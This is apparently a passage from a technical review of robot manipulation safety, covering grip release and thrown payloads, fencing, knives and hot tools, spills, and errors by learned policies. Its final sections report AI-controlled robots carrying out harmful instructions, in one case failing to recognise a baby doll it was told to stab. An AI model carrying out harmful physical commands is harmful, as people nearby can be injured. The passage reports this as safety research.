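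*FlipItRight* (Dawne and Park, 2026) shows how much the grasp can affect a throw even when the robot knows the object in advance. Dawne and Park had an industrial arm throw four objects so that each would turn in the air and land on a chosen face. They gave the planner each object's mass and dimensions, and it calculated the throws from the laws of motion, without a learned policy. Of 120 throws, 108 succeeded. All 30 throws of a 150 g block succeeded, but only 23 succeeded with an elliptical cylinder of the same mass and central cross-section, although the arm followed the same planned motion. Dawne and Park attribute this to the cylinder's curved surface, which flat fingers could not grip the same way each time.

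A secure grip can conflict with a clean release. In tests, a thinner 100 g block slipped during the swing when the gripper used the force that had held a 150 g block. A stronger grip held it, but the delay between the fingers starting to open and the block coming free rose from under 2 ms to more than 20 ms. An object moving at 2 m/s travels 4 cm in 20 ms.

A learned policy usually commands the gripper as well as the arm. If it wrongly registers a mug as already on the table, it can open the fingers in mid-air, and the arm's speed and position may be normal when it does. Even a well-timed command can take effect late. Turcato, Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many robots do not synchronise arm and gripper in real time, and that small delays matter at high speed.

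Some robots are trained to throw objects. Turcato and colleagues trained a policy on a Franka arm to toss objects into bins, using a learned model of the object's flight and an estimate of the release delay. They also describe an earlier system that learned both the arm's motion and when to open the gripper. Throwing saves time and lets a robot deliver objects to places its arm cannot reach, so a zone limit on the arm does not confine the objects it throws.

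### Grippers that keep their hold

The most direct protection against a power failure is a gripper that stays closed without power. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (Cairnes, Ford and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a reasonable safety standard that a gripper should not change state when it loses power, since dropping something heavy or sharp during an emergency stop could hurt someone. Designers can do this with a spring that pushes the fingers together, a screw drive that the payload cannot turn backwards, or a valve that traps the vacuum in a suction cup.

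A gripper that stays closed without power can still drop its payload if the arm is moving when the power fails. A spring that presses with 60 N will hold a 5 kg payload while the arm is still, but not during a stop that requires 111 N of grip force. A vacuum gripper without power holds its payload only until the seal fails. A gripper that stays closed can also keep someone's finger trapped, so the people nearby need a way to open it by hand.

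In a technical report on end-effectors, ISO (2018) recommends considering the gripper's limits together with those of the whole application. These include the lowest friction between fingers and workpiece, the lowest suction, the range of payloads and the highest acceleration. The report has separate guidance for finger, vacuum and magnetic grippers. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes material from the report.

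The ISO report also calls for reducing and monitoring the grip force if the gripper could otherwise squeeze a person too hard. This can conflict with the need to hold the payload. The 111 N in the example already exceeds the round figure of 100 N used for contact with a body part in the earlier power and force limiting calculation. On a smoother object with a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger would need 186 N. Fingers shaped to support the object from below avoid much of the conflict because they don't rely on friction alone, but a shape that supports one object may not fit another.

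### Detecting slip

Touch sensors can detect an object beginning to slide, which may give the gripper time to tighten. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a pressure-sensing pad with an accelerometer that picks up the vibration of sliding. Either sensor alone can falsely indicate a slip, because pressure also changes when the gripper adjusts its grasp and vibration can come from the gripper's own movement. A neural network that used both detected 76 per cent of slips within 23.1 ms and wrongly reported a slip in fewer than 1.6 per cent of readings, in tests that included nine objects it had not been trained on.

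A payload in free fall drops only about 2.6 mm in 23.1 ms, so detecting a slip in that time is useful if the gripper can respond as quickly. But Jian and colleagues tested slips at 2 to 18 mm/s. A payload that loses all support passes 18 mm/s in less than 2 ms and would be moving at about 227 mm/s by the time of detection. Their results are therefore better evidence that the system can detect gradual slips than sudden ones, such as those a hard stop might cause. The system also performed less well when they moved it, without retraining, to a robotic hand that pinched objects between three of its five fingers, with false reports rising to 3.1 per cent.

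Even a low rate of false reports is a problem for a safety-rated function. The system takes 240 readings a second, so a 1.6 per cent error rate produces almost four false reports a second on average. If each one triggered a protective stop, the robot could hardly work, and the stops might shake the payload loose. Tightening the grip instead is more practical, provided the force stays within what the object and any nearby fingers can tolerate. Requiring several positive readings in a row would reduce false reports but use up some of the time saved.

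### Safety-rated release

A safety-rated function can also prevent the gripper from opening at the wrong moment. The learned policy still sends the release command, but the gripper opens only if the function confirms that the arm is nearly still and inside a permitted release zone. If the zone lies within 5 cm of a table, a 5 kg payload lands with at most 2.5 J of energy. The function needs only the position and speed that the motion monitor already measures, and control over the gripper's power or air supply.

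ISO's report on end-effectors allows either the robot or the end-effector to provide such safety functions. It bases their performance level on the risk and notes that the end-effector and workpiece can pose more severe hazards than the robot's motion. A gripper that carries engine blocks over a walkway may therefore need a more reliable safety circuit than one that sorts paper cups.

Controlled release prevents a mistaken command from dropping the payload, but it doesn't stop the payload from slipping or a suction cup from failing. It also relies on a fixed release zone, so the robot can drop the payload on the floor if someone has moved the table. Handing an object to a person is harder still because the gripper has to let go in mid-air, close to the person's hand.

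### Guards against thrown payloads

A fence that separates people from the robot can also stop a thrown payload. EU machinery law requires guards to protect against falling or ejected objects where possible, as Landi, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) note in *Full guard testing for ejection in machines*. ABB's *Product manual* (2015) for its IRB 2600 robot requires a fence that can withstand the force of a load dropped or released at maximum speed. The installer must calculate this speed from the axis speeds and the robot's position in the cell.

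The 115 J figure often cited for fence strength represents a person walking into the fence from outside. *How strong must guard fencing be?*, by the machine guard manufacturer Axelent, traces it to a test in ISO 14120 that uses a 90 kg soft body moving at 1.6 m/s, which has a kinetic energy of 115.2 J. ISO 14120 sets no minimum for impacts from inside, so the machine's designer has to derive one from the risk assessment. The soft-body test and the standard's test with a small, fast projectile are both optional, because they are in annexes that ISO (2015) marks as informative.

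A worked risk assessment from Axelent considers a robot that loses a 4 kg part at up to 10 m/s. At that speed, the part has 200 J of kinetic energy, nearly three quarters more than the person in the standard test. According to Axelent, ordinary guard fencing can resist impacts of 1,200 to 2,500 J from hard objects, so most fences should stop this part easily. But a large robot can throw much heavier objects. A 100 kg casting thrown at 5 m/s carries 1,250 J, slightly more than the weakest of these fences can resist.

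A guard can fail even if its panel is rated for the impact energy. Landi and colleagues fired a 100 g projectile at a large machine-tool guard at about 78 m/s (roughly 300 J). A 5 mm polycarbonate window withstood a hit in the centre. In another test, a hit near the edge of a larger window shook it loose from its mounting, although the material survived. Axelent considers the projectile test unsuitable for guard fencing, and robot payloads are usually much heavier and slower than the projectile. Even so, a heavy payload could also cause a fence to fail at its posts or fixings.

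Height matters as well, because the usual rules for placing a fence account for people reaching over it, not objects flying over it. A table DGUV reproduces from ISO 13857 requires a 1.4 m fence to stand at least 1.1 m from a high-risk hazard at a height of 1.4 or 1.6 m. A payload released at 1.5 m and thrown upwards at 45 degrees would clear that fence at any speed above about 3.1 m/s. A taller fence or a roof over the cell would stop it, but neither is an option for a robot that works among people.

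## Sharp, hot and otherwise harmful tools

A knife, soldering iron or running drill held in a robot's gripper can seriously injure someone at any speed the motion monitor allows, because the injury depends mostly on what touches the skin, how hard it presses and how long the contact lasts.

### Pressure at a point or edge

Pressure is force divided by area, $p = F/A$. A force of 100 N spread over 1 cm² of skin gives a pressure of 1 MPa, while the same force on 1 mm² gives 100 MPa. A force limit does not distinguish between these contacts, so the integrator has to measure pressure with the tool the robot will use.

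The contact limits also come from experiments with blunt objects. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) note that the standard thresholds are based on the onset of pain and on contact areas of about 1 cm² or more, and that the standards advise avoiding contact with edges and corners. None of the earlier hand-injury studies they reviewed used an unrounded edge; the closest used small objects with rounded edges.

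Any cut is worse than the pain these limits are meant to prevent. Fraunhofer IFF's *Research and Development in Robotic Systems* describes a proposed lowest category of injury, limited to superficial injuries that heal without medical treatment and do not break the skin.

How deep a blade goes depends on the energy available to push it. If the tissue resists with a force $F(x)$ at depth $x$, the blade stops at the depth $d$ where

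$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + W = \int_0^d F(x)\,dx$$

The energy available to drive a blade into the body is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2 + W$, where $m$ is the effective mass behind the blade, $v$ is its speed at contact and $W$ is the work the motors do after contact. A speed limit reduces only the first term. If the motors keep pushing, $W$ can be much larger than that term, and a slow arm can drive a blade as deep as a fast one. Skin tends to resist a blade more than the soft tissue beneath does, so a blade that has broken through may need little extra force to go deeper.

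### The DLR knife experiments

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested a robot arm fitted with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver (*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, 2011). They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that no looseness would soften the contact.

In the first tests, the arm drove the kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for collaborative robots. The programmed target lay 8 cm inside the block. The arm did not react to the collision, and the knife went in 35 mm with a contact force that reached 220 N.

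By a rough calculation, the motors supplied most of the energy that pushed the knife in, because the controller kept pushing towards a target inside the block. If the force rose in proportion to the depth, pushing the knife in took about 3.9 J. The whole 14 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s has only 0.44 J of kinetic energy. Halving the speed would have removed about 0.3 J and left the energy from the motors unchanged.

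A force limit would have helped, though not immediately, because on the same assumption the force would not have passed 100 N until a depth of about 16 mm. These depths are for silicone and do not predict wounds in flesh.

The group also ran tests on a pig's leg. With the safety system off, some of the stab wounds would have been deep enough to kill a person, according to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010). *Are you still doubting collaborative robots safety*, a blog post by the robot gripper maker Robotiq, gives the speed of one set of these tests as 0.64 m/s. With the system on, the cuts were shallower, and sometimes the tool did not penetrate at all. Haddadin then tested the system on his own arm.

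The safety system, a prototype collision detector, used a model of the arm's dynamics together with torque and position sensors in every joint (Beciri, 2010, *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea?*). The model predicted the torque each joint needed for the planned motion, and an unexplained difference between the predicted and measured torque indicated that the arm had touched something. The researchers used a force sensor at the wrist only to measure the results.

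Detection works better against stabs than against blunt blows. Haddadin and colleagues point out that a rigid blunt impact ends too quickly for a realistic robot to soften it, although such impacts pose little danger at up to 2 m/s if the person is free to recoil. A stab can be lethal, but it develops slowly enough for the robot to react. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes at least 0.14 s to travel 35 mm.

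When a robot brakes on contact, its speed affects how far the tool travels before stopping. If the controller takes 10 ms to detect contact and the arm then brakes at 10 m/s², the tool travels another 5.6 mm after first contact at an initial speed of 0.25 m/s, and about 27 mm at 0.64 m/s. Skin and muscle deform a little before they break, so a tool that stops within a few millimetres may leave no wound.

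These results support combining a speed limit with fast collision detection, but they came from a research prototype, not a safety-rated function. A very sharp blade drawn lightly across the skin may cut with less force than the controller can distinguish from joint friction. Detection is harder still when the robot's job is to cut. A robot that trims meat has to press its knife into it, so the controller cannot treat every unexpected force as a collision.

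### Corners and edges without a motor behind them

In drop tests in 2024, Kirschner, Haddadin and others measured the effect of impact alone by letting weights of roughly 0.5 to 8 kg fall onto animal tissue at 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. The tissue rested on a support and could not recoil, much like a hand trapped against a table. The falling weight carried a straight 90-degree wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a thin sheet, all unrounded and made of aluminium.

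The tests included 351 impacts on pig dew claws, which stood in for human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. The pig claws mostly suffered imprints and cuts in the skin. At speeds above 1 m/s, the pointed corner also injured muscle, and the sheet damaged bone when the mass was 2.6 kg. The drumsticks mostly suffered muscle injuries and fractures.

Pig skin took much more force to cut than chicken skin, averaging 496 N compared with 78 N for the pointed corner, and 1,279 N compared with 93 N for the wedge. Pig skin can be thicker than human skin and is toughened by heat treatment during slaughter, while chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand. Human skin may well fall between the two, but that range is too wide to set a force limit. The lowest average, 78 N, is below the round figure of 100 N used earlier for a permissible contact force.

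Kirschner and colleagues then used the results to choose speeds for two tasks on a real robot. The arm pushed a Phillips screwdriver towards a wooden wall at 0.1 m/s with a pig claw in between. The tip hit the bone region in 16 of 19 attempts and left eight imprints but no open skin, muscle or bone injury. A circuit board moving at 0.2 m/s struck the claw in all 13 attempts and left 13 imprints, again without open injury.

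These checks show that a robot can carry some pointed objects near hands without breaking the skin, even when it traps the hand. However, Kirschner and colleagues had chosen an arm posture that kept the effective mass low, at 1.50 kg for the screwdriver and 1.92 kg for the board. The effective mass of a Franka arm, a model common in research, is typically 3 to 6 kg. At 6 kg, the arm would have to slow to about 0.11 m/s to match the energy in the circuit board check. A learned policy chooses its own postures, so the effective mass can change from one attempt to the next.

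A hand that can recoil is less likely to be cut. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) used two pendulums, one on the human side carrying a pig's foot and one on the robot side carrying the same metal shapes. They made 720 impacts with 3 to 9 kg on the robot side. The figures below are for a 6.4 kg pendulum on the human side, which represented a whole arm.

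| Shape | Skin cut, all speeds up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Thin sheet | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

A limit of 0.5 m/s prevented all cuts from the wedge and the sheet, but the pointed corner still cut the skin in one impact out of six. With the lighter 2.6 kg pendulum, which represented a hand and forearm, none of the shapes cut the skin at speeds up to 0.5 m/s.

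Most real collisions happen at an angle. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) made 1,080 impacts in which the metal struck at an angle and scraped along the skin. At 45 degrees, 11 per cent of the impacts caused a cut, an abrasion or a deeper injury, compared with 19 per cent at 70 degrees, which is closer to head-on. It took more than twice as much energy to cause injury through scraping contact as through perpendicular contact, so they recommend using perpendicular impacts for cautious estimates.

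They also calculated energy thresholds for scraping contact of 0.78 J for the pointed corner, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge. These figures mark roughly the lowest 5 per cent of injury cases, so injuries can still occur below them. The corner's threshold is also close to the lowest energy they tested, and they call for further tests with gentler impacts.

### Why the same speed gives different injuries

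At a target speed of 0.25 m/s, the kitchen knife sank 35 mm into silicone, while the pendulums usually left at most an imprint on pig skin. The largest mechanical difference is that the pendulums had no motor. A 9 kg pendulum at that speed has about 0.28 J of kinetic energy and stops once that is used up, but a robot whose target position is still beyond the skin can keep pushing.

The finding that angled contact causes fewer injuries should not be applied to knives. A 90-degree corner is blunter than a kitchen knife, whose faces meet at a narrow angle. Slicing also differs from scraping a metal corner along the skin, because drawing a sharpened blade along its edge usually reduces the force needed to cut.

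A clamped body part cannot recoil. Comparing their pendulum and drop tests, Kirschner and colleagues report that an unclamped foot tolerated more than twice the robot mass and speed that a clamped one did, and that clamped claws were easily cut at speeds of 0.25 m/s and above. The usual reduced speed is therefore not low enough to rule out cuts when a corner traps a finger against a table.

An integrator can use these results if the shape of the edge and the effective mass of the arm are known, and the motors stop pushing on contact. The thresholds do not apply if the robot might pick up a kitchen knife instead.

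### Heat and contact time

A hot object can burn someone with almost no force. The injury depends on how warm the skin gets and for how long, which makes the object's material as important as its temperature. When two thick bodies touch, the surface between them quickly reaches a temperature of about

$$T_c = \frac{e_o T_o + e_s T_s}{e_o + e_s}$$

where $T_o$ and $T_s$ are the starting temperatures of the object and the skin. The quantity $e$ is thermal effusivity, which describes how readily a material gives up or absorbs heat at its surface. It is roughly 14,000 for steel, 1,200 for skin and 500 for wood, in J/(m²·K·√s). If skin at 33 °C touches an object at 80 °C, the contact temperature is about 76 °C for steel but only 47 °C for wood.

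ISO 13732-1, the standard on contact with hot surfaces, gives burn thresholds, which are the surface temperatures above which contact of a given length causes a burn. For one second of contact with bare metal, the threshold is roughly 65 to 70 °C. For one minute, it is 51 °C for bare metal, 56 °C for glass, ceramics and stone, and 60 °C for plastics and wood. For ten minutes, it is 48 °C for all of these materials, and for eight hours or more it is 43 °C.

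Slowing the robot can make a burn worse. Suppose a robot drags a hot metal surface 5 cm long across someone's fingertip. The contact lasts 0.2 s at 250 mm/s but 1 s at 50 mm/s, which is long enough for metal at 70 °C to burn. A slower arm gives people more time to move away before contact, and someone who feels the heat will usually pull back. But someone whose hand is trapped or has little feeling may not.

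A protective stop can also prolong contact with a hot tool. If a robot locks its brakes while a hot pan presses someone's forearm against a counter, the pan stays there until someone moves the robot. Even a 55 °C pan that would be harmless for a second can burn skin within a minute. Backing away is a better response to heat if the robot has clear space behind it.

Neither approach is much use with a soldering iron. The tip often runs at about 350 °C and can burn skin almost instantly, so the robot has to keep it covered or away from people. An integrator can specify a distance for a permanently mounted iron. A household robot that picks up a baking tray would need to detect whether the tray is hot from the oven, which joint sensors cannot do. A temperature sensor in the gripper could, although the handle it touches may be much cooler than the rest of the tray.

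### Sprays, lasers and running tools

Some tools can injure people at a distance. An airless paint sprayer may work at about 200 bar, a pressure that drives a liquid with the density of water out of a nozzle at up to about 200 m/s. The jet can force paint through the skin close to the nozzle, and the mist can reach someone's eyes or lungs farther away. The usual separation distance does not account for the reach of the spray.

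A laser beam can cross a room and reflect off a shiny workpiece. If a protective stop halts the arm but leaves the laser on, the beam heats a single spot and may start a fire. Integrators therefore enclose high-power lasers and wire the safety circuit to shut off the beam when it stops the arm.

An arm's joint sensors do not measure the motion of a running tool. The rim of a 125 mm grinding disc at 11,000 revolutions per minute moves at about 72 m/s, even when the arm is stationary. If the disc weighs 100 g, it stores about 130 J, roughly a thousand times the kinetic energy of a 4 kg effective mass moving at 250 mm/s. The disc can keep spinning for several seconds after the power goes off, so people need to stay clear for longer than the arm takes to stop.

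In a factory cell, the integrator can connect a grinder's power supply to the robot's safety circuit. A robot running a learned policy might instead pick up a cordless drill and press the trigger with its fingers. The drill runs on its own battery, so the controller cannot cut its power. If a protective stop freezes the hand, the fingers may hold the trigger down and keep the drill running. A gripper that stays closed without power would have the same problem.

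### Tool-direction limits and covers

Under a tool-direction limit, the monitor compares two unit vectors, $\mathbf{t}$ along the configured tool and $\mathbf{n}$ along the centre line of the permitted cone, and checks that

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{n} \geq \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the largest permitted angle between them. For example, an integrator might require a knife to point straight down, give or take 30 degrees. A 20 cm blade can then stick out sideways by at most 10 cm. This protects someone standing beside the table better than someone whose hand is on the table under the blade.

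The check has gaps even when the monitor has the correct tool setting. The cone does not follow people, so a direction that points away from one worker may point towards another who has walked round the table. If the limit covers only the direction of the tip, the wrist can also turn the knife about its long axis, without changing $\mathbf{t}$, so that the cutting edge faces a person.

When a robot grips a loose knife, the blade may not point in the configured direction. Suppose it is off by 40 degrees. When the monitor calculates an angle of 30 degrees from vertical, the blade may be at 70 degrees. It then sticks out sideways by almost 19 cm, but the monitor still registers a permitted direction.

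Covers can shield people from a tool's sharp parts. A spring-loaded sleeve can surround a screwdriver bit and slide back only when the robot presses it onto a screw. If the sleeve touches a person first, it spreads the force over a larger area. A sheath does the same for a knife while the robot carries it, and a switch can confirm that the sheath is in place before the arm leaves the cutting area.

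A cover has to fit the tool, however. A sleeve made for a short bit leaves the tip of a longer one exposed, and a sheath protects nobody if the robot picks up a different knife. Limits on tool direction also depend on knowing which tool the robot is holding. An operator can store each tool in a dock with an electronic tag, so that the controller loads the matching direction, cover and speed limit. A robot that takes tools from an ordinary kitchen drawer lacks this information unless another device supplies it.

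### A knife handed over blade first

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a knife. The robot, running a learned policy, grips the knife by its handle because the handle is easy to hold. The arm then extends towards the person at 200 mm/s, blade first, and stops a short distance from their hand.

A robot can hand someone a knife while moving below the 250 mm/s limit and staying inside its zone. If the integrator allows people to approach once the arm is still, the robot can meet that condition too. Separation monitoring could keep the arm farther away, but it would also prevent handovers of harmless objects. A force limit would not trigger until someone touched the knife.

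If a person reaches out while looking at something else and hits a blade held by a stopped robot, the energy of the impact comes from the person's own movement. Kirschner and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives the effective mass of a hand as 0.6 kg, so a hand moving at 1 m/s has about 0.3 J of kinetic energy. A robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has only 0.08 J at 200 mm/s, and none after it stops.

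Grasping the blade can be worse than bumping into it. If the fingers press with 10 N on 20 mm of an edge that is 0.05 mm wide, the pressure is 10 MPa. The same force on 1 cm² of the handle gives 0.1 MPa. A force limit of 100 N would not trigger in either case. If the gripper holds firmly, the person may pull harder and draw the blade through their fingers. A gripper that opens when it senses a pull would shorten the contact, but it would open whether the person pulled the handle or the blade.

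A robot that presents a knife blade first made the mistake several seconds earlier, when it chose to grip the handle. To offer the handle, it would have had to hold the knife by the blade, which is harder to grasp securely but doesn't harm metal fingers. Once the arm is in front of the person, turning the wrist may still point the handle towards them, but the gripper covers part of it. Putting the knife down and gripping it again is more reliable.

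The simplest protection is to avoid handing a knife directly to a person. The robot can place it on a table with the handle towards the person, then move its arm away. A safety-rated release function could partly enforce this by allowing the gripper to open only when it is just above the table. The function would not check which way the handle faced, and it would also prevent the robot from handing over harmless objects such as a sponge.

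## Wrong objects, spills and other task-level errors

A task-level error is a mistake about what to handle, where to put it, or when or how to act. Such an error can injure someone even if the object is neither sharp nor hot, the robot doesn't drop it, and every movement stays within the certified limits.

Many such mistakes are only quality defects, such as putting a box of tissues on the wrong shelf. The same arm movement can be dangerous, depending on the object and who might come across it. For example, if a robot puts a bottle of drain cleaner on the shelf where a family keeps its juice, a child may drink from it.

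Whether a task-level error counts as a hazard also depends on the definition of harm. ISO 12100 excludes damage to property and the environment, but the *harm* entry (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, includes both. Robotics researchers often measure damage to objects, so their results are not direct measures of injury.

### Kinds of task-level error

A robot may pick up the wrong object. Suppose a cleaner swaps the vinegar and the bleach on a shelf, and someone then asks the robot to pour vinegar into a kettle to remove limescale. If the robot reaches for where the vinegar used to be, it pours bleach into the kettle.

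The robot may also take the right object to the wrong place, as with the drain cleaner, or put a tea towel on a lit burner. The safety instructions in *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, tell the robot to check that burners and appliances are safe to use and that a spot is clear and stable before it puts an object there.

Sometimes each action is harmless and only the order is wrong. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that has to water a plant next to a live power strip. Moving the strip first is safe, but watering first pours water beside live sockets. Either order can leave the plant watered and the strip at a safe distance, so inspecting the final scene would not reveal the mistake. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a guide to the 2014 standard for personal care robots, gives an example in which the wrong order could injure someone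 more directly: a robot that carries people should make sure its passenger is correctly seated before it moves off.

A robot can also choose the right object, place and order but handle the object badly. It may fill a cup of tea to the brim, or prepare a salad with a gripper that has just held raw chicken. *SafeManip* treats a gripper that may be contaminated as unsafe until it has been cleaned.

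Finally, a robot can carry out an instruction that it should have refused or questioned. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave a two-armed robot instructions such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a lithium power bank into a pot of water, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The robot can sometimes resolve the problem by asking a question. One model refused in about half of its toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. Other requests have no safe version, such as cutting a battery with a knife, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues class as inherently unsafe.

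### A mislabelled bottle and a hammer over glass

Suppose someone has refilled a water bottle with drain cleaner, and a robot sent to fetch a glass of water reads the label and pours. A careful person with the same information would have done the same, so the mistake belongs to whoever refilled the bottle. But if the liquid was blue, the robot had evidence against the label and should have stopped. The difference matters to a developer improving the robot's policy, but a risk assessment has to cover both cases because the person drinks drain cleaner in each.

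*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of hazards before, during and after a task, counts insufficient clearance as a violation even when no harm results. In its example, a dumbbell has to stay well clear of a pair of glasses. This seems right, because an error can raise the risk without causing harm every time. Suppose a robot carries a hammer over a glass bowl 20 times a day, and its gripper drops the hammer over the bowl once in 1,000 trips. The hammer will hit the bowl about once every 50 days. If a clear route was available, taking the route over the bowl is an error even on the days when nothing falls. It is a safety error under ISO 12100 only if the broken glass could injure someone, for example by getting into food.

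### Harm at a distance and after the stop

Task-level errors can harm people who are far from the arm and outside any zone monitored by sensors. Water spilled into a power strip can shock someone the arm never touches. Bleach and ammonia release a toxic gas when mixed, and the gas can spread to someone on the far side of the room. A laser scanner around the robot keeps people away from the arm but does not contain the gas, and a fence does not stop spilled oil from running onto a walkway.

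The harm can also come long after the error. If a robot leaves a pan holding half a litre of water at 20 °C on a burner that delivers 1 kW to the pan, the water boils after about 3 minutes and is gone after about 22. By then the robot may have been back at its charger for 20 minutes. The dry pan then overheats and may start a fire.

Other errors take longer to cause harm. If a robot leaves a bottle 7 cm wide on a shelf with 3 cm of its base over the edge, the bottle stays up because its centre of mass is still 5 mm inside the edge. Someone who slams a cupboard door a week later may shift it far enough to fall. If bacteria from raw chicken get onto warm food and double every 20 minutes, they multiply about 4,000-fold in four hours, and whoever eats the food may not fall ill until the next day.

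A protective stop cannot undo these errors, and it can cause one. If someone walks into the protective field as the robot reaches to turn off a burner, the arm halts and the pan stays on the heat.

To detect delayed harm, a checker has to examine what the robot leaves behind. *SafeStage* monitors the scene for a fixed period after the task and checks the final arrangement. This can catch a bottle that topples immediately, but for the pan and the chicken, the checker also needs to predict what will happen hours after that period ends.

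### How liquids spill

Liquid spills from an open container when its surface reaches the rim, and either tilt or acceleration can bring it there. In a cylindrical cup of radius $R$, with the liquid a distance $f$ below the rim at rest, this happens when the surface makes an angle $\beta$ with the base such that

$$R\tan\beta = f$$

A cup 8 cm across with 1 cm to spare spills at about 14 degrees.

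If an integrator has set the tool centre point in the middle of a cup the robot is holding, the wrist can turn the cup upside down around that point while the point's computed speed stays at zero. Limiting the wrist joint's speed would only make the liquid pour out more slowly.

Acceleration has the same effect on an upright cup. Under a steady horizontal acceleration $a$, the surface settles at an angle given by $\tan\beta = a/g$, so the 8 cm cup spills above about 2.5 m/s². This threshold does not depend on speed. A cup that jerks from rest to 0.25 m/s may spill, even though the surface stays level in a cup moving in a straight line at a constant 2 m/s once the liquid has settled.

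Liquid also sloshes, which carries it beyond the steady angle. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, represent it as a pendulum whose rod stays at right angles to the surface. For a cylinder filled to depth $h$, the length of the pendulum is

$$l = \frac{R}{\xi\tanh(\xi h/R)}$$

where $\xi \approx 1.84$ is a constant for the lowest sloshing wave. With water 6 cm deep in the 8 cm cup, $l$ is about 2.2 cm and the water swings back and forth every 0.3 s.

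In this model, if the cup is moving horizontally at the reduced speed of 250 mm/s and slows at a constant rate to a stop in 0.1 s, the surface swings to about 25 degrees and the water rises 19 mm at the wall. Stopping in 0.4 s reduces the angle to about 7 degrees and the rise to 5 mm. A protective stop from this speed can therefore spill a hot drink, even though the speed counts as safe under the standard for someone standing close by.

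Hynninen and Kyrki measured similar angles with water on a real arm. When the arm braked from just under 0.5 m/s without allowing for the liquid, the surface reached an angle of 21 to 26 degrees, depending on the depth. A controller that predicted the slosh kept the angle to 5 to 6 degrees. At another point on the path, the arm was moving only about 14 per cent more slowly, but the surface reached 8 to 10 degrees under ordinary braking. The cup was moving mainly downwards there, which probably explains most of the difference, since stopping a downward movement presses the liquid into the cup.

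Gentler braking can take more room, as with payloads that might slip. With water 6 cm deep, the stop from the higher speed took 0.99 s instead of 0.72 s, and a walking person could cover another 43 cm in the extra time. The method also assumes that the water's surface starts level with the cup and that the arm may move in any direction while stopping, which a zone limit might not allow.

Slowing the whole journey does not reliably prevent spills, as Ichnowski, Avigal and colleagues found in *GOMP-FIT* (2021). They had an arm carry open glasses of beads over a barrier, filling each so that the beads would just stay in at a tilt of between 15 and 45 degrees. A planner that minimised travel time without accounting for the contents spilled about 90 per cent of the beads. GOMP-FIT, a planner that limits the angle between the glass and the combined pull of gravity and acceleration, spilled none.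 It tilted the glass to counter the acceleration, as a cyclist leans into a bend.

When Ichnowski and colleagues gave two other planners as much time as GOMP-FIT, those planners still spilled between 37 and 100 per cent of the beads. The researchers attribute some of the spillage to the longer paths the arm took to fill the time. The percentages don't apply to hot drinks, because beads don't slosh like water, but the group did use GOMP-FIT to carry a filled wineglass without spilling.

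A tool-direction limit can restrict tilt, but a strict one also prevents pouring and the banking that kept the beads in the glass. The safe tilt angle depends on how full the cup is. With 3 cm between the liquid and the rim instead of 1 cm, the 8 cm cup can tilt to 37 degrees before it spills. A tool-direction limit also doesn't prevent overfilling, since a robot can pour 300 ml into a 250 ml cup without tilting or jolting the cup.

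### How a learned policy comes to err

Some errors begin with the instruction. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and "the can" may mean an open tin of soup or a can of compressed air. A policy can also respond to a word without connecting it to the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to associate the word "red" with a downward movement, so they could move the arm down even when the red object was at the top.

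Training data can encourage such shortcuts. Demonstrations recorded in one scene often show only a few tasks, so a policy can predict the task from the picture alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a learned policy built on a network trained on images and text). Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7 per cent of its familiar tasks. When it was given a new task in a familiar scene, its gripper touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of runs and the object from the original task in 65.6 per cent.

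In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a swap similar to the one with the vinegar and bleach bottles. They switched the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies sent the gripper almost exclusively to the old location, and the sixth, π0.5, usually did too. Inside π0.5, however, the attention linked to the object's name had moved with the object, so the network had information about the new location.

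To find out why the arm did not follow the moved object, the researchers blocked in turn two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route from words to action raised it to 64. The policy therefore uses the object's current location, but a learned association between the words and the old location usually overrides it. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead the arm to it, so a test in the original layout does not expose the problem. In a broader test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised the rate of reaching the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, but nearly half the attempts still failed.

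Policies also misidentify objects. Sun and colleagues had general-purpose AI models control the robot from camera images, and found that misidentification was the most common reason the models failed to refuse harmful instructions. In one task, a baby doll was beside a loaf of bread, and the instruction was to stab whatever was not the bread. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll and described it as a bag. The models also seemed to check for harm mainly at the start. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first camera image.

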